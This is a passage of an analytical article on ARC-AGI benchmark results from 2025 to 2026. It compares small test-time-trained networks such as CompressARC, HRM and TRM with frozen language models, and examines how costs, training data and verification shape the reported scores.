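A fair version of the claim is that NVARC's system roughly matched Gemini 3 Pro for a quarter of the cost, but NVARC's 27.64% was a favourable live result, and the value of machine time is not directly comparable with Google's price per token.

The phrase "4B model" also leaves out part of the system, because NVARC's score came from an ensemble that included the recursive network. If the small number of weights is what makes the result notable, Giotto.ai's model is at least as notable, since it scored nearly as high on the live leaderboard with a twentieth as many weights.

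### The training that the price leaves out

The more serious omission is the work done before the test. NVIDIA says that NVARC moved the complex reasoning into the production of its training data. Larger models helped invent the puzzles, a checking stage discarded most of them, and the small model then learned from the rest. ARC Prize counts the cost of a commercial model's lengthy reasoning about each task, because it happens during the test, but leaves out much of NVARC's cost, which was incurred beforehand.

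The ARChitects disclosed enough to give an idea of the size. Their main training run took 39 hours on eight H100 processors, or 312 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, this would cost $780. Spread over the 240 contest tasks, it adds

$$\frac{39 \times 8 \times \$2.50}{240} = \$3.25$$

to each task, more than 15 times the official 20 cents. Their cost per task would then exceed the $2.20 that ARC Prize lists for Claude Opus 4.5, whose own training cost remains uncounted.

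Developing an entry also takes more computing than a single run. Lambda, Hartmann's employer, lent the team 16 H100s for the last two weeks of the contest. If they ran continuously, they provided 5,376 processor-hours, worth about $13,400 at the same price, or $56 per contest task. The team had one to three other machines throughout the contest and used another with eight A100s for about three weeks, mainly for synthetic puzzles that the team later abandoned. Smaller networks can also need a lot of training beforehand. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), Ronan McGovern trained a network with seven million weights for 48 hours on four H100s before fine-tuning it within the contest's limits.

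Like OpenAI with o3, Google and Anthropic almost certainly spent far more in total on training Gemini and Claude, but they can spread that cost over far more uses. A team that published its weights could spread its training cost over later ARC tests, and after enough of them the full cost per task would be close to 20 cents. For the contest's 240 tasks alone, 20 cents per task covers only a small part of the computing cost.

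## Small networks trained on the evaluation tasks' own examples

Three small networks drew attention in 2025 because they scored well on ARC without any training on text. NVARC's winning entry that year included a version of one of them, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). All three learned from the demonstration pairs of the tasks they were tested on, so their scores are adapted scores. Only CompressARC, the smallest, trained a separate network for each task.

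| | Weights | Trained on | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | One task at a time | 20% | 4% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 27 million | All evaluation tasks together, plus other public tasks | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | All evaluation tasks together, plus other public tasks | 44.6% | 7.8% |

### CompressARC's loss

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) start from random weights for every task. They rely on the principle of minimum description length, under which the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data. A program that prints all of a task's grids, with any output allowed for the unknown test grid, is shorter if it uses the task's rule than if it stores every cell separately. The shorter program will probably apply the rule to the missing grid as well.

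Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu train a network that turns a set of random numbers $z$ into a full set of grids. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ and the mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ of the distribution that $z$ comes from, to lower

$$L = \text{KL}\big(N(\mu, \Sigma) \,\|\, N(0, I)\big) \;-\; \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{known cells}} \log p_\theta(c \mid z)$$

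The first term measures how much information about the task $z$ holds. Each number in $z$ would normally have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and leaving it that way costs nothing. Moving it to a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(2^2 + 0.1^2 - 1 - \ln 0.1^2\big) \approx 3.8 \text{ nats, or } 5.5 \text{ bits}$$

The second term is the cost of correcting the network's mistakes. A cell that could equally well be any of ten colours costs 3.3 bits, and a cell that the network predicts with near certainty costs almost nothing. A fact that takes 5.5 bits to store is therefore worth storing if it settles two such cells. (In practice, Liao and Gu give the second term extra weight.)

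The 2-by-2 task from the first section shows how this can produce an answer. The network has to reproduce both the input grid with a single 1 and the output grid full of 1s. Storing the colour once and using it for both grids adds less to the loss than storing it twice. For the test pair, reproducing the known input requires $z$ to store an 8, and the network reuses that colour to fill the unknown output with 8s. The loss covers the test input, which the usual form of test-time training leaves out, but not the test output.

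The loss does not include the length of the weights. Liao and Gu argue that other parts of the program take up most of its length, but 76,000 weights at 16 bits each would take up 1.2 million bits, while eight grids of the largest size hold only about 24,000 bits. It is safer to regard the loss as a preference for simple descriptions, given this network, than as the length of a real program.

Liao and Gu also built a good deal of knowledge about ARC into the network. Rotating the task, exchanging its colours or reordering its pairs changes the network's output in the corresponding way, so the network doesn't need augmented copies to learn these symmetries. They added operations suited to grids, such as shifting by one cell, and used the public training tasks to guide the design. A U-Net, a standard image-processing network, solved only 0.75% of the evaluation tasks when it was likewise trained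 on each task alone. The description "no pretraining" is accurate, but much of the 20% score depends on this built-in knowledge.

In one task that Liao and Gu examined, the solver must colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. The network produced the dividing lines after 50 training steps and the right colours for the side boxes after 350. By the end, only four of the 18 arrays in $z$ still held information, mainly the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions. In some repeats, one of these four arrays lost its information, and the network then usually failed. But the successful run shows that gradient descent on one task can find something very like the rule a person would state.

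Training takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes per task. The 400 evaluation tasks would take more than five days on one processor.

### HRM and the training loop of TRM

Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, an AI laboratory in Singapore, introduced HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025). Its design, based on ideas about the brain, connects a slow module for planning with a fast one for details. In *Less is More* (2025), Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network and called the result TRM. *Less is More* won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, and CompressARC came third.

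TRM works on a draft of the output grid, $y$, and a scratch state, $z$, which holds intermediate calculations. (This $z$ has nothing to do with CompressARC's.) For each input grid $x$ with a known output, training goes as follows:

1. The program sets $y$ and $z$ to fixed starting values.
2. The network updates the scratch state six times, $z \leftarrow f_\theta(x, y, z)$, and then the draft once, $y \leftarrow f_\theta(y, z)$.
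3. The program runs step 2 three times in all. Only the last of these rounds counts when it computes the gradient, which saves memory.
4. It compares the draft with the correct output and updates the weights.
5. It keeps $y$ and $z$ and returns to step 2 with the new weights, up to 16 times. If the network predicts that its draft is already correct, the program moves on to other examples early.

The loss in step 4 is

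$$L = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y^*_i) \;+\; \text{BCE}\big(q,\, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y^*]\big)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct grid, $\hat{y}$ the draft turned into colours, and $q$ the network's estimate of whether the draft is right. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is small when that estimate is accurate. Each weight update follows $3 \times (6 + 1) = 21$ passes through a two-layer network, so a very small network does the work of one with 42 layers.

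Deep supervision, which corrects the weights after every draft, teaches the network to improve a draft at any stage. HRM also uses deep supervision, but computes its gradient from only the last two passes. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, taking the gradient through a whole round raised TRM's score from 56.5% to 87.4%. The advantage on ARC-AGI-1 is much smaller, since TRM leads HRM by about 17 tasks out of 400.

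The repeated passes TRM makes when answering also add little to its ARC score. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a version of TRM that ARC Prize had released for verification. The model scored 38.25% after the first recursion step and 40.5% at the end.

### One network and a label for every task

The input $x$ in this loop is a single grid. HRM and TRM never receive a task's demonstration pairs as examples to consult, as a language model does in its prompt. They receive a label instead, a list of numbers that belongs to one task. Training adjusts the labels together with the weights:

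$$\min_{\theta,\, e_1, \ldots, e_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{(x, y) \in D_i} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, e_i)$$

Here $D_i$ contains the demonstration pairs of task $i$, and $e_i$ is the task's label. The $N$ tasks include every evaluation task, and each rotated or recoloured version of a task has its own label.

In the 2-by-2 task, the network would learn to output a grid of 1s when given this label and a grid with a single 1, and likewise for the 4 and the 6. At test time it receives only the label and the grid with the 8, so all its information about the rule has to come from the label and the weights.

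| | A fresh copy per task, as in Akyürek and colleagues' procedure | HRM and TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Result of training | Separate LoRA matrices for each task | One set of weights and many labels |
| Given with the test input | The task's demonstration pairs | The task's label |
| Practice on other test tasks | No | Yes |
| Handling a new task | Train another copy, or just put the pairs in the prompt | Create a label and train again |

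Some of the 2024 systems also trained one set of LoRA matrices on many test tasks at once. Their prompts still included the demonstration pairs, so the models could attempt a new task without further training, though less successfully. HRM and TRM can't do this, because a new task has no trained label. When Roye-Azar and colleagues kept the grids and weights the same but gave TRM a blank label or another task's label, its score fell from 40% to zero.

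They suggest that each label may select a stored program that the shared network runs. If so, training only a new label might be enough for a new task. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, Ronan McGovern tested this by adapting a network trained on ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Training only the labels produced a score near zero, and adding LoRA matrices worked less well than updating all the weights. The new tasks were harder, which may partly explain the failure, but the shared network evidently didn't contain most of the programs needed for them.

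Joint training also gives a solver more examples to learn from. A fresh copy trains on about three pairs and their augmented versions, while HRM and TRM train on the pairs of all 400 evaluation tasks, which are closer in difficulty to the test than the public training tasks are. They get no extra information about any one task, but they get practice on the other evaluation tasks. A frozen language model that receives one task at a time doesn't get that practice during the test.

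### ARC Prize's analysis of HRM

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gave the first results for HRM on hidden tasks. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Its published score on the public ARC-AGI-1 set was 41% (later papers give 40.3%).

ARC Prize considered the nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 large but within normal variation. The standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so some of the drop may be due to chance. An overfitted model's score might have fallen to 10% or less.

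HRM's semi-private ARC-AGI-1 run took 9 hours 16 minutes and cost $148.50, or $1.48 per task. Most systems of this size answer puzzles for far less, but HRM first had to train on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs, so ARC Prize couldn't just give the published network 100 new tasks.

Konstantin Schürholt of Ndea, the company that Chollet and Knoop founded, then led experiments that changed one part of HRM at a time, using the public evaluation set.

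| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| More or fewer passes through the two modules | Lower |
| Two refinement loops in training instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight refinement loops instead of one | Roughly doubled |
| Trained with up to 16 loops but answering after one | More than 15 points above a model trained with one |
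| Fixed 16 loops instead of learned stopping | Within a few points |
| Trained on the 400 evaluation tasks only | 31%, down from 41% |
| 300 augmentations per task instead of 1,000 | Nearly the same |
| 30 augmentations per task | Within 4% of the maximum |

A refinement loop corresponds to one pass through steps 2 to 5 of TRM's training. Jolicoeur-Martineau gives more exact values from the same analysis. An ordinary model scored 35.7%, against 39.0% for HRM, and training with several loops instead of one raised the score from 19% to 39%. The brain-inspired modules therefore contributed little compared with the repeated corrections during training. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent study, also found that HRM did about as well without its slow module.

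When ARC Prize removed the 400 public training tasks and 160 ConceptARC tasks from HRM's training data, HRM scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score. From this, ARC Prize concluded that HRM is essentially test-time training without pretraining, like CompressARC.

That is right about where most of the learning came from, but the network still learned from 400 tasks together. ARC Prize acknowledged this and guessed, without running the experiment, that training on each task separately would lower HRM's score to about 21%, CompressARC's level. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Mithil Vakde (mvakde), later reported a similar experiment on his own small transformer. Its score fell from 44% to 20% when he trained it on each task separately. His model isn't HRM, but the result makes ARC Prize's guess more believable and suggests that learning across tasks can account for more than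 half of such a system's score.

Of CompressARC, HRM and TRM, only CompressARC starts from scratch for a specific task and trains only on that task's examples, although Chollet and colleagues later described all three this way in ARC Prize's technical report.

### Frozen language models as baselines

Jolicoeur-Martineau's main ARC table lists TRM beside frozen language models:

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
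|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | Unknown | 28.6% | 0.7% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Unknown | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Ordinary network, direct prediction | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The original table separates pretrained models that reason in words from those with "small-sample training", but that heading doesn't make clear that the small sample includes pairs from the test tasks. According to the abstract, TRM beats most language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters, and the press repeated the comparison under headlines such as The Decoder's *Tiny AI model outperforms o3‑mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ARC‑AGI benchmark*.

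Some critics called this training on the test. ARC Prize rejected that charge in HRM's case because the network never trains on the outputs that determine its score. The contest has also allowed weight updates on the demonstration pairs since 2024. Vakde defends his own model in the same way. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the test taker must not know what the test will be, and some readers took this as a ban on this kind of training. Vakde thinks the rule applies to the people who design a system, and he is very probably right, given how many prizes test-time training has won.

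Vakde also trained an earlier model on the test inputs, without their outputs. He still considers this fair, since every solver receives the test inputs, but he dropped it partly to avoid arguments about it. The HRM paper also mentions including the evaluation tasks' test inputs. HRM learns to turn inputs into outputs, so an input alone would give it little to learn from.

The scores are still not comparable. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, galen, argued that the choice of models to compare HRM with made its improvement look larger than it was. In galen's view, the ARC result mostly shows how well data augmentation and ordinary training work, which CompressARC had already shown. ARC Prize's experiments largely support this. The ordinary network that scored 21%, the only one in the table that looks like a fair baseline, lacked HRM's refinement loops, and a transformer with those loops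 came close to HRM in ARC Prize's tests.

Vakde changed how he compares his scores after similar criticism. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, he had placed his public score of 27.5% on a chart of hidden-set results that included language models. For the 44% model, he writes, "I only compare against models that do similar test time training", and his chart compares it only with HRM, TRM and CompressARC.

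Some of his reasons concern advantages that language models have, since they may have learned the public answers and their cost per task leaves out training. He also accepts that training on all test tasks at once is unusual and that dividing the cost of such a run by the number of tasks makes little sense. The comparison is therefore unequal in both directions. TRM has trained on the test tasks' own pairs, while a language model has seen far more other data, and there is no reason to expect these advantages to cancel.

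Another approach is to sort the results by training data, as Liao and Gu do in a table. The table starts with systems trained on nothing, continues with those trained on the target task, all the test tasks, or the training and test tasks, and ends with o3, which was trained on data from the whole internet. It shows that HRM scored higher than CompressARC but also used more training data. The table still mixes public, semi-private and private scores, but it labels them.

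The most useful baseline would be a language model that had also trained on the demonstration pairs, and such results already existed. On the same 400 public tasks, Akyürek and colleagues scored 47.1% with an eight-billion-parameter model and no program search, and Franzen and colleagues scored 71.6%. Jolicoeur-Martineau's table includes neither result. TRM is still remarkable for its size, but it did not outperform language models that adapted to the tasks.

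Even its size depends on what one counts. Vakde objects that the figure of 7 million leaves out more than 100 million trained numbers in the labels. The paper describes 960 tasks for ARC-AGI-1, about 1,000 augmented versions of each, and a network width of 512. If every version has its own label of that width, the labels contain

$$960 \times 1{,}000 \times 512 \approx 492 \text{ million}$$

numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself. The total would be 0.07% of DeepSeek R1's size, above the 0.01% in the abstract. Only one label is active at a time, so 7 million is a fair count of the shared network. But the labels store what the system has learned about each task, and a comparison of total size should include them.

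TRM's training for ARC took about three days on four H100s, or 288 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that costs $720, or $1.80 for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. Vakde trained his model in an hour and a half on one gaming GPU for 67 cents in total, so most of TRM's training cost was evidently not needed to score about 44%.

### Later results and who verified them

Similar systems have since reached much higher scores on the public tasks. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) reports a score of 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 for VARC, the image-based network that Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck also tested. The paper's abstract describes VARC as well ahead of other systems trained from scratch and, in a separate comparison, as competitive with leading language models.

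In September 2026 the technology company Cognizant announced a transformer with 75 million weights. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes training it from scratch on ARC-related data, including the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100. Much of the method was already used in the Kaggle entries, including two-dimensional positions, augmentation, rules for rejecting impossible grids, and ranking by probability under several versions of the task. The model also learns to predict four cells ahead instead of one, which raised the score from about 70% to 76%.

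Eight such models together scored about 80%. On ARC-AGI-2, one model scored about 17% and the eight together about 22%. A faster version took 17 minutes to train and test and scored about 44%, the same as TRM.

Unlike HRM and TRM, Cognizant's model has a demonstration pair in its prompt, so it could in principle attempt a task it had not trained on. Its 76% score doesn't show how well it would do on such a task, because it had trained on pairs from every task in the test. Cognizant notes that its cost includes training, while the costs usually given for frontier models do not, and cautions that this is not a direct comparison of everything the two kinds of system can do.

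N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, a smaller release, gives a rough idea of how much such a model gains during the test. Its transformer, which has 50 million weights, scored 9.0% with a single answer before test-time training, and 47.75% with test-time training, 128 augmented candidates and two attempts. Some of that rise comes from the extra candidates and the second attempt. In Roye-Azar and colleagues' test, voting over 1,000 versions raised TRM's score by 10.75 points.

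ARC Prize verifies results on the semi-private sets and treats public scores on its community leaderboard as self-reported. By that standard, most of the scores for these networks are unverified:

| System | Score | Test set | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 32% | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC Prize |
| HRM | 2% | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | ARC Prize |
| McGovern's version of TRM | 6.67% | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Kaggle contest |
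| TRM | 44.6% | ARC-AGI-1, public | Its developer |
| CompressARC | 20% | ARC-AGI-1, public | Its developers |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | ARC-AGI-1, public | Its developer |
| N8python's transformer | 47.75% | ARC-AGI-1, public | Its developer |
| Cognizant's transformer | 76% | ARC-AGI-1, public | Its developer |

McGovern's result dates from November 2025. The contest allowed about 1/32 of the compute needed to train TRM from scratch, so he started with his pretrained network, which had scored 10% on the public tasks, and trained it for 12,500 more steps on the hidden tasks' demonstration pairs. Like the original TRM, he trained one network on all the tasks together rather than a separate copy for each task.

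More preparation didn't help. A network trained on more data, with twice as many passes through it, scored 4.25%, and one trained for much longer on a small set of hard tasks scored 1.27%. The model page for a later version, *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training*, reports no semi-private score because Kaggle no longer offered the L4 processors needed for a new run.

Cognizant's 76% would probably be lower on hidden tasks, as HRM's score and the ARChitects' 2024 score both were.

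## 2026: both kinds of system pass 85% on ARC-AGI-2

At the end of 2025, the best commercial model without an outside program solved 37.6% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and NVARC had won the contest with 24.03% on the private tasks. A year later, commercial models and contest entries had both passed 85%, the Grand Prize threshold. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that nobody had reached this threshold in 2024 or 2025. The commercial models had frozen weights. The contest entries ran offline on downloadable models, and it is unclear from the reported results whether the leading entries updated their weights during the test.

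### Commercial models above 90%

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | OpenAI |

The rise from 37.6% to 92.5% took about seven months. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto calls GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task negligible and rates the model the best for its price. Claude Opus 5 matched the earlier top scores at slightly higher cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

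The order of the three 2026 models is weak evidence of which is best. With 120 tasks, a score of 92.5% has a standard error of 2.4 points, and a lead of 2.5 points is only three tasks. The GPT-6 Astra score also comes from OpenAI's own launch table and, unlike the others, has not been independently checked.

ARC Prize's official scores count only what the language model does without an added program around it. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro needed Poetiq's program, at about $30 per task, to reach 54%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a later version of that program, in which GPT-5.2 writes code for each task, the system runs and repairs the code, and several independent runs contribute to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, without any such program, scored 38.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro did with Poetiq's.

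### What the colour names show

A frozen model may still have had a lot of ARC practice before the test. The clearest sign is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta although its prompt didn't mention colours. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis, lists such colour names as evidence of overfitting and as a reason for the ARC-AGI-3 redesign.

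Luck is unlikely to explain this, because a model trained on data that listed ARC's ten colours, but not which digit each belongs to, would get both of these right by chance one time in 90. If the training data had contained nothing about ARC, nothing would have prompted the model to mention colours at all.

But the colour code is easy to pick up. Programs that draw ARC grids contain it, and so do many articles about the puzzles. Gemini could have learned it from a few such pages or from thousands of solved tasks that Google had included in the training data on purpose. It would have made the same remark either way, so the colour names don't show how much ARC material the data contained.

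As with o3-preview, Gemini is more likely to have benefited from practice with the format than from memorised answers. It evidently recognised the test, although under ARC Prize's testing policy the test taker must not know what the test will be.

So a model can be frozen at test time and still have been prepared for ARC-AGI beforehand. In 2024 a reader could reasonably assume that GPT-4o had no special preparation, because OpenAI had disclosed none. That assumption was no longer possible for the "tuned" o3-preview. Gemini 3's preparation is visible, but its extent is unknown.

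Measuring the benefit would require training a model with and without the ARC data, the test that was missing for o3. Two contestants, Nguyen Minh Thang and Trinh Thi Phuong of VNU University of Science in Hanoi, ran a loosely similar test on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable reasoning model with 27 billion weights. They report in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* that they had the model attempt public ARC tasks, kept 1,036 chains of thought that ended in the right grid, and trained the model on them.

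In single attempts, the model solved 57 of the 172 test inputs in the public evaluation set before this training and 63 after it. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the 1,036 examples included solutions to 61 of the set's 120 tasks. Elsewhere in the paper, versions of the model with ARC training solve between 52 and 57 inputs, no more than the original.

Extra ARC training therefore did little for this model, though earlier ARC data may have helped it. If Alibaba's own training already included plenty of ARC material, another thousand examples would add little.

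The same model's results also show that familiarity with ARC is not enough for a high score. In ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private tasks, the original Qwen3.8-27B scored 1.5% with reasoning switched off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at the highest effort, which cost $0.45 per task. The weights, and any knowledge of ARC in them, were the same each time. About 41 of the 42 points depended on letting the model reason, though earlier practice may have taught it how to reason about grids.

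### The 2026 contest rules

The ARC-AGI-2 contest opened on 25 March 2026 and accepted entries until 2 November. Its main rules, set out in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, were the same as in 2025. Entries had two attempts at each test input and no internet access, and the final ranking was based on the private tasks.

ARC Prize required teams in all its 2026 contests to publish their own code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Any outside code or method they used had to have at least an open-source licence that allows public sharing.

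The hardware was also the same as in 2025, four L4 graphics processors for 12 hours.

ARC Prize had decided to make this the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2, so the main prize would go to the top score even if nobody reached 85%. A pre-launch version of the rules offered $425,000 for first place, provided the winner published the code, took part in an interview and met a condition on the type of solution. It offered another $200,000 to the first eligible entry above 85%.

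As in 2024, the rules neither required nor prohibited weight updates. In 2024, however, the open models small enough to run on the contest machine answered badly unless they were retrained. By 2026, teams could download models that reason at length and run on the contest machine, so the contest could test these frozen models against retrained ones on equal terms.

### Frozen and retrained models on the same machine

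Nguyen and Trinh made that comparison by running both kinds of system within the contest's limits. They obtained scores on the 120 semi-private tasks from 189 runs. In earlier comparisons, such as o3-preview against the Kaggle entries, the systems' budgets differed by a factor of hundreds.

| System | Weights during the test | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's 4B model, no test-time training or search | Frozen | 10.42% | 1 |
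| NVARC's 4B model | Updated | 28.96% | Mean of 4 |
| The same, with more domain training and better scheduling | Updated | 33.06% | Mean of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, early version | Frozen | 26.81% | 2, same score |
| Qwen3.8-27B, final version | Frozen | 44.03% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Frozen | 56.67% | 1 |

The best frozen model scored 23.6 points higher than the retrained model's best average, a gap of nearly four standard errors even if one treats the two results as independent. The frozen models are much larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of weight updates. On this evidence, though, a large reasoning model was the better use of 12 hours on four L4 processors.

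Test-time training still mattered a great deal for the small model, which scored 28.96% with it and 10.42% without it. This is close to the threefold gains in earlier contests, but training was not the only difference between the two versions. The frozen version also lacked the depth-first search for probable grids, and Qwen3.8-27B chose its final answers.

The adapted score also depended on the training settings. With steps a fifth as large, the score was 25.69%. With 160 exercises used twice, instead of 128 used once, and a slightly lower search threshold, it fell to 20.00%. A much smaller version with half the exercises and a limit of 12 minutes per task scored 12.50% and left some inputs unanswered. Each of these results comes from a single run. Repeated runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, but the larger drops are much bigger than that.

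#### How the time limit shapes a frozen model's score

Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 490 tokens per second on the contest machine. The 240 tasks contain about 340 test inputs, which gives

$$\frac{490 \times 43{,}200 \text{ seconds}}{340} \approx 62{,}000 \text{ tokens per test input}$$

That is roughly the length of one o3-preview sample. It allows one long attempt at every input but not two.

The limit matters because the model rarely answers correctly when its chain of thought is interrupted. In a test on the public evaluation set with a cap of 64,000 tokens, the model hit the cap in 168 of 344 attempts and had to answer at once. It was right in 14 of those attempts. When the model finished by itself, it was right in 42% to 86% of attempts, depending on length. Harder tasks also take longer, so some of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. Raising the cap to 88,000 tokens didn't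 help because the program ran out of time before it had reached every input, and the score was 18.89%.

The final version spends its time as follows:

1. It starts a long first attempt at every test input before it begins any second attempt.
2. The software that runs the model enforces the cap on each chain of thought.
3. After each answer, the model writes a Python program for the task's rule.
4. The system runs that program on the demonstration pairs. If it reproduces them, its output for the test input can serve as the second answer.

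This procedure uses transduction for the first answer and induction for the second. The score of 44.03% is close to the 42.36% that ARC Prize measured for the original model without the 12-hour limit. Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the improvement over 26.81% to this procedure, not to their ARC training.

A fault in how the model was run had also lowered the score until it was fixed. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes produced its end-of-turn marker in the middle of its reasoning, often while listing the rows of a grid, and the software then returned an empty answer. On ten tasks chosen as a check, this happened in 11 of 26 requests. Blocking the marker and asking for the answer in a separate request raised the number of inputs solved from 5 to 8 out of 13, with no further training on the puzzles.

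#### Fitting a larger model into memory

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion weights but uses 6 billion of them for each token. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This makes the model fast for its size, but all the experts must be kept in memory.

The four L4 processors have 96 gigabytes of memory in total. The memory not used by the model's weights holds its stored calculations for the tokens it has already processed, so less free memory means fewer tasks at a time. Nguyen and Trinh removed the less useful experts, first reducing them to 384 per layer and then to 296. They also kept part of the stored data at lower precision and reserved more memory. Together, these changes raised the capacity from 0.55 million tokens to 1.96 million.

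They chose which experts to keep based on how often the router selected each one on ARC training tasks, and also kept some that the model needs for writing programs. The resulting model is frozen during the test, but this selection had already fitted it to ARC. As in other cases, describing the model as "frozen" leaves out this preparation.

#### More synthetic puzzles did not help

NVARC's 2025 win had suggested that large numbers of checked synthetic puzzles improve a small model. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a generator with stricter checks than usual, which produced 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks. Each rule had to behave differently from the others on a fixed set of test grids. A task passed only if its input-output pairs ruled out a shortlist of similar rules and 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying a demonstration output, failed to solve it.

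None of the additional training data raised the score. Further domain training of NVARC's model on 1,920 records of public ARC tasks gave an average score of 31.72% before the scheduling changes. A model trained on those records plus the whole synthetic collection scored 28.61%.

The synthetic tasks differ from real ones in ways that may explain this. Every input grid contains six colours and a strip showing what each colour does. The output has the same shape as the input in only 10.2% of pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set. The generator's own test shows that the rules are varied, but training on varied rules in an unusual style may be poor practice for ARC. NVARC's model had also already been trained on a collection that was about 90% synthetic, so it may have had little left to gain.

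### Program search beside a retrained model

Other 2026 entries added program search to a retrained model. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which uses program search without a neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot uses detectors for simple patterns to guide its search for short programs that reproduce a task's grids. It solved 16 of the 120 public evaluation tasks (13.33%), using 30 seconds per task on an ordinary processor, which Case and Danger price at $0.000035 per task.

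AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest machine, so running it beside NVARC's system adds little time. The combination scored 31.53% on the live standings, which Case and Danger take as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together. NVARC's system alone averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs. The run-to-run standard deviation is about two points, so the combination's 2.6-point lead is weak evidence for their claim.

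*ARCANA* (2026) describes a system with 48 million weights that writes programs, revises them over several rounds and updates its weights at test time with LoRA. It reports 32.5% accuracy. Removing test-time training lowers accuracy by 7.5%, the second-largest loss among the components tested this way. The paper's comparison table lists NVARC as a LongT5 model, although NVARC's main model was Qwen3-4B, so its figures for other systems should be read with some caution.

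All of these scores were far below the eventual winners'.

### The results of 4 December

ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. According to the news site Paktechstan, four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model with support from the mathematician Simon Frieder, came first with 91.25%. Tufa Labs, which had worked with MindsAI in 2025, came second. The four teams shared a bonus of $150,000, less than the $200,000 in the early rules.

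Chen's score of 91.25% on the 120 private tasks has a standard error of about 2.6 points. It is more than two standard errors above 85%, so it is unlikely to have passed the threshold by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the semi-private set, which is 1.25 points higher, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points. These tests therefore don't show that either system is better, although Chen's had to run offline on four modest processors.

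The rules required the winning systems to use models that anyone can download, run without the internet, make their code public, and fit the contest's budget. If ARC Prize values a run at $50, as it did in 2025, the cost is again about 21 cents per task. This figure reflects the price of the machine rather than a measurement of what Chen's program used.

The reported results do not show how the four ARC-AGI-2 systems worked. Paktechstan describes no method for any of them and names no base models. It mentions symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation only in connection with the skills that the interactive ARC-AGI-3 tests. The code is open, so the methods can be checked, but the scores and the press account alone don't show whether Chen's 91.25% came from an adapted model or a frozen one.

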